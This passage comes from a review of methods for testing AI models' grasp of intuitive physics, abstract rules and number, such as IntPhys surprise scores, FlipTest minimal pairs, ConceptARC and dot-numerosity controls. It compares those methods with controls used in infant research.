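Piloto and colleagues also had to guard against a visual shortcut. In one of their tests, a plank falls on a block. It should come to rest propped up on the block, but in the impossible video it ends up flat on the floor. A model could pass just because its error is always higher for flat planks, so they added a pair of videos with no block, in which a flat plank is possible and a propped-up plank is not.

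Suppose a model's error depends only on how the video ends, and is F for a flat plank and P for a propped one. Its surprise score is then F − P with the block and P − F without it. These scores have opposite signs, so the model gets exactly half the pairs right. To do better, its error has to depend on what happened earlier in the video. IntPhys builds the same safeguard into sets of four videos.

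### V-JEPA and the 98% result

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a video world model that predicts internal representations instead of pixels. It had learned by filling in large masked blocks of ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials, and nobody had trained it to spot impossible events. Its prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of the possible-impossible pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (a larger set of simulated scenes) and 62% on InfLevel (real filmed scenes).

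The researchers also tested 20 untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about objects, so if it scores well above 50%, something is wrong with the videos or the scoring. On GRASP, the untrained networks averaged between 54% and 58% on several concepts. V-JEPA was the only model that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three benchmarks. The researchers calculated surprise in the same way for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, but it did only slightly better than the untrained networks.

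The breakdown by concept comes from five copies of a smaller V-JEPA, which is why its IntPhys scores are below 98%.

| Benchmark | Concept | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
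| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures reveal little about what it had learned, because those videos depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds at a time, so it could not use that information. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if every cup were an ordinary one, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, which suggests that the relabelled pairs contain a visual shortcut.

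Garrido and colleagues gave all the models another advantage by trying several context lengths for each concept and reporting the best score. They wanted to know the best performance each model could reach. But picking the best of several results raises the score, even for random guesses, and infants get no equivalent help, since nobody adjusts their memory to suit the concept being tested. With one context length for every concept, V-JEPA's scores dropped slightly but stayed above chance. On IntPhys, the researchers could avoid choosing a context length by taking the lowest error across all of them at each starting frame.

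The 98% also depends on having two videos to compare. On the private IntPhys test set, when V-JEPA's average prediction error was used to identify the impossible video in a pair, its error rate was under 0.3% on every concept, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people. When the researchers instead compared unpaired videos, using each video's highest prediction error, V-JEPA's error rate was 19% to 30% across concepts, and people's was 24% to 38%. The model's result is still impressive, but its lead over people is much smaller.

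Some psychologists believe that infants are born with core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects and a few other things. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA's success shows that a learner does not need it. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every IntPhys concept. However, it went through those hours about 2,000 times, equivalent to about 30 years of viewing. The experiment shows that a network can learn such expectations from video with enough repetition, but it does not show how babies acquire them.

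### Models that answer in text

The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which take in video but produce only text. These models do not predict future frames, so they have no prediction error to measure. The researchers instead showed them both videos, told them that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which one. The models did little better than the untrained networks.

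This test is different because a text model has to follow the instruction, keep two videos apart, compare them and name one to answer correctly. V-JEPA does none of this, because the researchers' program compares its two errors and picks the larger. Hu and Frank's finding that small language models can fail a task because of its extra demands applies here too. Gemini, for example, did not pick either video 10% to 15% of the time, perhaps answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted this as a mistake.

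Being asked a question also gives a model an advantage, because the question reveals that one event is impossible, which an infant or V-JEPA is never told. The comparison shows that these text models could not do the task as posed, but it is weak evidence that V-JEPA had learned more about physics than they had. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers could also check the probabilities it gave the two options. These were nearly equal, so the model did not have a clear preference that was obscured by a badly worded reply.

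### IntPhys 2

After V-JEPA came close to a perfect score on IntPhys, Meta built a harder version. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,416 photorealistic videos that test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). Something always hides the key moment, and often the camera does this by turning away and back. As in IntPhys, the videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, it bounces off a brick that blocks the path or rolls straight on when there is no brick. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes.

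| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

On the main set, the models scored close to chance, even though the researchers reported each model's best result from many runs with different settings. People judged one video at a time, and their score is a majority vote of three.

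V-JEPA's drop from 98% to 54% means that its success on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is much of the reason, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. If so, the model might have the right expectation but lose track of the object. The table also weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that predicting in an abstract representation is the key to learning physics. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel-type model, because its representation exists to reconstruct images, yet it scored 85% on the original IntPhys.

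Later researchers looked for knowledge of physics in the models' internal representations. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations to separate possible IntPhys 2 videos from impossible ones. It was right 58% of the time on new scenes. The same method gave 49% for a version of VideoMAE and 50% for basic statistics about colours and movement. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for similar classifiers on a range of models, including some that generate video. The models therefore do not seem to hold much knowledge of physics that prediction error fails to measure.

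Meta FAIR keeps the correct answers for the held-out videos private, so developers can get a score on them only by submitting answers to its *Leaderboard*. This protects the test from contamination. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the gap between people and the best AI may now be smaller than the table shows.

### Learning from a baby's point of view

Babies learn about objects from a few months of looking around. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on footage closer to what children see would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three small children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52% in the same study, and the V-JEPA trained on 128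 hours of cooking tutorials scored 54%.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and suggest that children may also learn from their own movements. They may be right, but a test on which every model scores near 50% cannot show which kind of video is better.

The amount of training differed too. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from the saved model that the SAYCam network had processed only about 260 hours of video, counting repeats. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had processed the equivalent of decades of video. Xu and Cai also trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger head-camera collection, for about 1,500 hours, and tested it on older and easier benchmarks. Its final scores were around 50% on Physical Concepts and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. This is still far less training than the original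 V-JEPA received, so nobody has yet fairly tested what a model can learn from a baby's view of the world.

### Where in the picture does the error rise?

If a ball vanishes, a model that predicted it would be visible should make its largest extra error where the ball ought to be. The usual surprise score averages over the whole picture, so it can't show whether this happened. Xu and Cai therefore marked the frames and patches where the possible and impossible videos visibly differed, and calculated a local score from only those patches.

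The local and global scores can have opposite signs. In one pair, the local score was 0.069, which is correct, but the global score was −0.017. This can happen when small negative scores across the background outweigh the positive scores where the event occurs. V-JEPA divides each picture into 196 patches. Suppose the vanished object covers 10 of them, with a score of 0.07 on each, and the other 186 average −0.02. The global score is then (10 × 0.07 − 186 × 0.02) / 196, or about −0.015.

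Xu and Cai compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, using an early version of their BabyView model.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The model got 66 pairs right by the usual measure, but 19 of those had the wrong result at the point where the impossible event happened.

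That rate shouldn't be applied to V-JEPA's 98%, because this early model was right on only 44% of pairs by the global score and 47% by the local score, so it had no real ability for either score to detect. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training began, 59% after 12,000 steps, and 89% again at the end. Because agreement was so high in the untrained network, agreement alone is not evidence of understanding.

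The result does mean that earlier averages need checking. A global score can show that the impossible video produced more error, but not that the vanished ball caused it. The paired videos in IntPhys match pixel for pixel apart from the event, so extra error in the background must also result from the event, because the network mixes information from different patches. That error may still be a side effect that has little to do with object permanence. For other models, localising the error sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them. On continuity in Physical Concepts, the original V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%, while the SAYCam model fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of the SAYCam model's apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture.

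Local scores can also mislead. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had higher error at the marked place in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect this was because an object moved there only in the possible video. An empty patch of floor is easy to predict, so error there can be low even when a ball should be present.

### Impossible or just hard to predict?

Hristov and colleagues tested for this problem with 256 simulated scenes. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening. In both cases, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling.

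| Setting | Possible event | Impossible event | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Ball stops | Ball falls through | Negative |
| Opening | Ball falls | Ball stops in mid-air | Positive |

A researcher who tested only the opening would conclude that the model expects unsupported objects to fall. The platform test shows that the model's error tracked the ball's movement, whether or not that movement was possible. This is the same problem as with the flat plank, and it is why the reversed pair is essential.

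Hristov and colleagues also looked for an error cut-off above which they could call an event impossible. The best cut-off was 54% accurate and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events. On another set of videos, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model had higher average error when the researchers replaced a clip with a single frozen frame, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture. Changing the colour of a whole clip lowered the error.

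Some researchers use a colour change as a control for visual novelty. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found that their model's prediction error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when it suddenly changed colour. They took this to suggest that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But real objects don't suddenly change colour either, and Garrido and colleagues count such a change as a physical violation. A model that ignores it would therefore pass the LeWorldModel test but fail Garrido's. Hristov and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and two similar models and found that colour changes did raise prediction error.

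### What a surprise score can support

V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys is good evidence that it has learned to predict, in simple animated scenes, that hidden objects will still be there. The videos come in balanced sets of four, so a model cannot score that high just by finding balls that stop, or empty spaces, harder to predict. Its predictions must depend on what it saw before the object disappeared. V-JEPA's near-chance result on IntPhys 2 rules out a broader claim about its performance, though a lack of memory may partly explain that result. Even a perfect score would not show that the model can recognise an impossible event or use what it has learned to answer a question, because the researcher, not the model, compares the prediction errors.

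Another control from infant research would suit video models well. In a 1987 experiment, a toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in it. Infants aged five and a half months looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough to show in the window but never appeared there than when it was too short to be seen. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They did not look longer at the impossible event, presumably because they could explain it by one rabbit going in and another coming out. Researchers could first show a video model the same two rabbits. This should reduce the model's error at the empty window if the error comes from an expectation about a hidden rabbit, but make no difference if it comes only from how the window looks.

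## How do controlled stimuli expose a right answer reached the wrong way?

Infants sometimes give the response an experimenter predicted, but for a reason the experimenter hadn't considered. In the dispute over whether babies prefer helpful characters, for example, each side answered the other with a new control.

### The helper and the hinderer

In 2007, J. K. Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet show about a climber, a wooden disc with googly eyes. The climber twice failed to get up a steep hill. On its third try, either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. The infants watched both events until they habituated. When they were then offered the two puppets, most reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat a third party.

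To test whether the infants just liked upward movement, the researchers replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. New groups of infants were no more likely to choose the puppet that pushed the block up than the one that pushed it down, which ruled out that explanation.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out another difference. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, but never after the hinderer's push. The researchers varied the timing of the bounce, and ten-month-olds chose the character paired with it, even if that was the hinderer. In a separate test without bouncing, seven of eight infants preferred a neutral character to the helper, perhaps because they disliked seeing the helper bump into the climber.

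Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants may not have understood what Scarf's climber wanted. The original climber's eyes were fixed on the hilltop. Scarf's climber had loose pupils that dropped with gravity, so it looked downhill for much of the show. Hamlin tested infants on the videos from both laboratories and, at the same time, ran a second experiment with new videos to compare the effects of gaze and bouncing.

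| Experiment | Climber's eyes | When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After help | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, 2007 videos | Fixed uphill | After help | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf's videos | Loose | After help | 9 of 24 |
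| Hamlin, new videos | Fixed uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | Loose | After help | 12 of 25 |

In the new videos, infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill and never bounced, but not when it bounced without looking uphill. This counts against the bouncing explanation. But infants in Hamlin's laboratory did not choose the helper after watching Scarf's videos, which should have made them do so.

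Later studies cast doubt on the preference itself. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the 2007 study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference either, according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference, but used a different scene and measured looking instead of reaching. The original effect may be weaker than it first seemed, or may depend on the procedure. Either way, researchers spent years designing controls to explain a result they had seen only in small groups of infants.

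### Minimal pairs, matched controls and sweeps

With AI models, researchers can run thousands of trials and control the stimuli far more precisely than in a puppet show. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for video world models with a benchmark called FlipTest. A model receives one picture and a short text that names the possible outcomes, then generates a video of what happens next. For example, a box sits near the edge of a desk and will either stay there or fall.

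FlipTest has three levels of control. The first uses *minimal pairs*, two stimuli that differ only in the feature that decides the correct answer. In one pair, the centre of a cube is 2.9 cm inside the edge of a desk in the first picture and 2.9 cm past it in the second. The model gets credit only if the cube stays on the desk in its first video and falls in its second. A model that guesses at random gets half the pictures right on average, but only 25% of the pairs. A model that always makes the cube fall also gets half the pictures right, but none of the pairs.

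A model could pass some pairs because it changes its answer whenever the picture changes at all. The second level therefore adds *matched controls*, which are changes of the same size as the critical one that leave the correct answer unchanged. Each group has four pictures, at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the tipping point, where δ is a small fixed amount. If a box falls when more than 50% of it hangs over the edge, and δ is 4 percentage points, the four pictures show overhangs of 38%, 46%, 54% and 62%. Each step adds 8 percentage points, but only the step from 46% to 54% changes whether the box should fall.

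The crossing flip rate is how often the model's answer changes at the middle step. The same-side flip rate is how often it changes at the two outer steps, on average. Then:

selective sensitivity = crossing flip rate − same-side flip rate

| Model's answers at 38%, 46%, 54%, 62% | Crossing flip rate | Same-side flip rate | Selective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, stays, falls, falls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
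| Falls, falls, falls, falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays, falls, stays, falls | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays, falls, falls, falls | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Random guessing also scores 0 on average, because the answer changes at half of all steps. The measure ignores direction, so a model that had the outcomes backwards would still score 1. However, it would fail the minimal pairs.

The model in the last row may understand that boxes fall when they hang too far over an edge, but put the tipping point in the wrong place. The third level, a *dense sweep*, can reveal this. It uses 30 pictures of the same scene with different overhangs, most of them close to the tipping point, and measures how often the model predicts a fall at each overhang. Ideally, this rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the tipping point. If it jumps too early, the model has misplaced the tipping point, and if it stays flat, the model is ignoring the overhang.

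### Where do the video models go wrong?

The best of the 11 video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 31.3% of the real-world pairs and 5.3% of the simulated pairs right, an average of 18.3%. That average is below the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because the models tended to show the same outcome for both pictures in a pair. If a model makes the box fall with probability *p* whatever the picture shows, it gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 0.5 but 9% when *p* is 0.9. Among pairs with clear videos, the models showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. Unclear videos also count as wrong, whereas the 25% figure assumes that every video is clear.

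Models that score below chance may still have learned something. When the models clearly showed different outcomes for the two pictures in a real pair, they were right in 307 cases and wrong in 55, whereas guessing would give an even split. For simulated pairs, they were right in 60 cases and wrong in 42. Real photographs may contain familiar cues, such as a cup that obviously hangs too far over a table, and many of the real pairs differ more visibly than the simulated ones.

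The matched controls, which use only simulated scenes, gave a clearer negative result. All 11 video models had a selective sensitivity between −0.07 and +0.07, and none differed reliably from zero. The deciding information was visible in the pictures, since Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in text, scored +0.46 on the same ones. It changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others.

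In the sweeps, the video models' curves were flat. Vision-language models produced S-shaped curves that rose too early, so their answers changed in roughly the right place, but they predicted too many falls and slides near the boundary. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 74% of the sweep pictures when it answered directly and on over 99% when it could write code to measure them, so most of its direct errors were errors of measurement.

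When Luo and colleagues also told the video models what should happen, the best model's score on the pairs rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could draw most of the outcomes but had not predicted which one to draw. It still failed on over a quarter of the pairs, which suggests it also had trouble drawing some of the events.

The models may still represent the overhang internally but not use it when they generate the video, perhaps because one outcome is much more common in their training data. Researchers could look for this information by training a classifier on the models' internal representations, as they did with V-JEPA 2. The comparison with text models also depends on the task. V-JEPA beat text models on IntPhys, where it did not have to give an answer, whereas in FlipTest a video model has to produce one outcome and show it convincingly.

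### Can models judge the videos?

Luo and colleagues had over 21,000 videos to score, so they used two vision-language models as judges. They gave each model only the video and instructed it to report what the video showed, even if that was physically absurd. A video in the main test counted as correct only if both models reported the right outcome.

The two judges agreed on 85.8% of the videos. In a sample of 600, one judge's labels matched a person's 79% of the time. That is a lot of error, but too little to explain the main result. One model scored 73.7% when told the outcome, which would have been impossible if the judges could not interpret generated videos. That score came from only one judge, but using one judge in the main test raised the best model's score on real pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%.

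Random misreadings also pull selective sensitivity towards zero. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, a true score of 0.46 would shrink to 0.46 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)², or about 0.17, which is still higher than any video model scored. Systematic mistakes would be more serious, and agreement between the two judges does little to rule them out, because both are Google Gemini models and may make the same mistakes.

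### Asking for the rule

Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached its answer, which they cannot do with a baby. Since the model's explanation may be wrong, they need to compare it with what the model did.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in 16 groups, each about one concept, such as "inside and outside". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced it, people did much better than machines. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 answered 75.6% of the puzzles correctly and people answered 73%, although o3 received the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

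Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state their rule along with their answer, then compared these rules with ones people had written in the original study. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often and choosing the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours, so changing those numbers could break it.

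The table covers correct answers only:

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the figure for people to 91.1%, which is the source of the usual comparison of about 70% with about 90%. The gap is probably real for o3 and Gemini, since nearly all of the people's unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect to close it. The comparison with Claude is less certain. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no numbers to exploit, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they were given numbers.

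The stated rules matched the models' answers in 92% to 98% of cases. This makes the rules more credible, but different rules can produce the same grid, so a match does not prove that the model used the rule it gave. The rules also varied between attempts when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, falling into the same category every time for only a little over half of those items.

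Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When given pictures, o3 produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often understood the puzzle but misjudged the size of the grid or put something in the wrong place.

These models are now old, and the two main follow-ups tested newer ones in other ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of each rule from the original ARC puzzles. The models had to write the rule as a program, recognise examples of it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer. They solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%.

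Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. To check whether varying the tests had an effect beyond this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Running five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for running the same kind of test five times. Testing a rule in different ways therefore finds extra failures, but much of the problem is that the model is unreliable even at one task.

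The researchers also report that models sometimes gave wrong answers even though they could write the correct rule as a program. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That figure is not very informative, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. There is no formal human baseline, so it is unclear how often people would also contradict rules they had written correctly.

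Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has a rule it can apply reliably. The models also did worse on these puzzles than on the public ones, which could be because the public puzzles were in their training data or just because the new ones are harder.

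### When does an altered item test the same ability?

Letter-string analogies show how difficult it can be to tell a better test from a harder one. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what pqrs changes to. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 did about as well as people on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. For example, in an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, "xlk" would change to "xlw". Mitchell recounts that people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. This suggested that the models relied on the familiar alphabet.

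Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which was hard for language models for reasons unrelated to analogy. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could write and run code. A change that is trivial for a person may be hard for a model, so people's steady scores don't show whether the models failed at analogy or at counting. These models are long out of date, but evaluators still face this problem.

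Beger and colleagues made a similar change to the ARC puzzles, replacing the ten numbers that stand for colours with symbols such as & and #. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC evaluation set fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They suspect the model had become too dependent on the usual number format during training. Since the rules of the puzzles are unchanged, the drop is good evidence that the original scores do not carry over fully to other formats. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because grids of symbols may also be harder for the model to read.

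To check whether an alteration has added an unrelated difficulty, researchers can test the extra step alone, for example by asking which letter follows k in the new alphabet. They can also look at the errors. A model that ignores the new alphabet should give the answer that is right in the ordinary one, whereas a model that loses its place should make more varied mistakes. The best altered items make the shortcut lead to a specific wrong answer. Scarf's show did this by having the climber bounce after the hinderer's push. If the new show had merely confused the infants, they should have chosen at random, but 12 of 16 reached for the hinderer.

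## Do neural networks have a sense of number?

A picture with more items usually differs in other ways too, such as having more ink on the page. Psychologists have spent decades separating number from these other features, so they already had well-developed controls when AI researchers began giving neural networks the same tasks.

### Subitizing, estimating and counting

Most people who see three apples know at a glance that there are three. Psychologists call this *subitizing*. It is almost free of errors but works only up to about four items. When a set is larger and there is no time to count, people estimate its numerosity, the number of items as perceived without number words. The ability to make these estimates is called the *approximate number system*, and infants and many animals seem to have it too. Getting an exact number for a larger set usually requires counting, which children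 take years to learn.

Estimates of the same set vary from one occasion to the next. According to Weber's law, their spread grows in proportion to the number of items:

standard deviation = w × n

Here n is the number of items, and w, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the estimates are. A standard value of w for people is 0.15. With 10 items, the standard deviation is 1.5, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 8.5 and 11.5. With 40 items it is 6, and the same share falls between 34 and 46. About 26% of estimates for 10 items would round to 10, but fewer than 7% of estimates for 40 items would round to 40.

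When people compare two sets, the ratio of their sizes therefore matters more than the difference. Someone with this Weber fraction would pick the larger of 10 and 12 dots about 80% of the time and do equally well with 40 and 48, but would be right only 59% of the time with 40 and 42.

Estimation alone cannot explain subitizing. At w = 0.15, someone estimating the size of a set of four would answer "four" only about 60% of the time, but people almost always get it right.

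### Why dot pictures need several controls

Suppose a researcher increases the number of dots in a picture from 4 to 16. She can keep one visual feature constant, but others will then change:

| What she keeps constant | Radius of each dot | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot size | Same | 4 times as large | 4 times as long |
| Total area | Half | Same | Twice as long |
| Total perimeter | A quarter | A quarter | Same |

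Spread causes the same difficulty, because dots that always fill the same region become more crowded as their number rises. Researchers therefore use several sets of pictures, each with a different control, and check whether the subject's answers depend on number in every set.

Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a test in which pigeons pecked left for one or two shapes and right for six or seven. They trained vision networks to answer "few" for one or two circles and "many" for six or seven, then also showed them pictures of three, four or five circles. The best networks produced the same S-shaped curve as people and animals, answering "many" more often as the number rose.

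One of these networks, Swin, made no errors on new pictures of the training numbers when the total perimeter was constant. But when networks trained on such pictures were tested on other kinds, they often labelled small sets "many" and large sets "few". Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that the networks had learned to use the total white area. At a constant perimeter, more circles means less white, so the rule "little white means many" works perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer on almost all other kinds of pictures.

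### Number-selective units

In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a network to reconstruct 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects, without labels giving the number of objects. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that the responses of some of its artificial neurons rose or fell steadily with number, while others responded to size. The researchers then trained a simple layer on top to compare sets, and the network's performance followed the pattern seen in people and animals, according to *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks*. But the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the experiment could not show that this ability would transfer to other kinds.

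*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) tested a network trained to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs. The researchers showed it 336 dot pictures, each with 1 to 30 items, in three sets: one with dots of random size and spacing, one with constant total area and density, and one with varied shapes and a constant spread. They called a unit number-selective if its response differed significantly with number (p < .01) but not with the set or the combination of the two.

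By this standard, 3,601 of the 37,632 units in the final layer (9.6%) were number-selective. A unit that preferred eight items responded most to eight and less the further the number was from eight, much like neurons recorded in monkeys. Units that preferred larger numbers were less precise, as Weber's law predicts. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small second network to judge from these units whether two pictures had the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

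Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Nasr and colleagues had used far too few pictures, 336 in total and seven for each combination of number and set. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. On the original small test, an untrained network with random weights had 12.8% number-selective units, more than the trained one.

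Zhang and Wu conclude that the network has no number sense, but their result only casts doubt on pure number detectors. It does not show that the network lacks information about number. To count as number-selective, a unit must show no significant effect of the picture set, and more pictures make even a tiny effect easier to detect. A unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to dot size will therefore pass a small test and fail a large one. Pure detectors can pass a large test, since about 60% of units still qualified in a network that Zhang and Wu had trained specifically on number. But that network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when they made the dot sizes 50% more variable, although it stayed high for up to four dots.

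A network may not need units that respond only to number in order to name numbers. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, trained an object-recognition network to label pictures with the number of dots they contained, from one to nine. It reached 99.6% accuracy, even though most units in its final layer responded to both number and picture type. Only 2.9% of the units in that layer that had been selective for number before this training kept their preferred number, and disabling them did not reduce accuracy.

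Research on untrained networks weakened the original claim further. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of a trained network and still found units tuned to number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirmed this but found that most of these units responded most to the smallest or largest numbers, and that they varied more than those in a trained network. A unit that responds more strongly when there is more on the screen would appear to be tuned to 30, so part of the effect may have little to do with number.

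### People and networks on the same pictures

Asking how much number affects a subject's choices may be more useful than asking whether anything else affects them. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in 40 people and 144 neural networks by having them choose which of two pictures had more dots. The networks first learned to reconstruct unlabeled dot pictures, and the researchers then trained a simple classifier on top to make the choice.

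The pictures varied independently in number, size and spacing. The researchers used the choices to estimate how strongly each property mattered, then combined the estimates into a single direction. An angle of zero between that direction and a feature would mean that the choices followed that feature exactly.

| | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
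| Networks after one pass through the training pictures | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

The networks' choices depended more on perimeter than on number after one training pass, but more on number after 200. Their Weber fraction improved from 0.32 to 0.22, which is within the range for children. Children's choices also come to depend more on number as they grow up, though the comparison is loose because one and 200 passes were arbitrary points to compare.

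Only 5 of the 40 people were free of bias from size or spacing, so most people would fail a test that required subjects to ignore everything except number.

### Vision-language models

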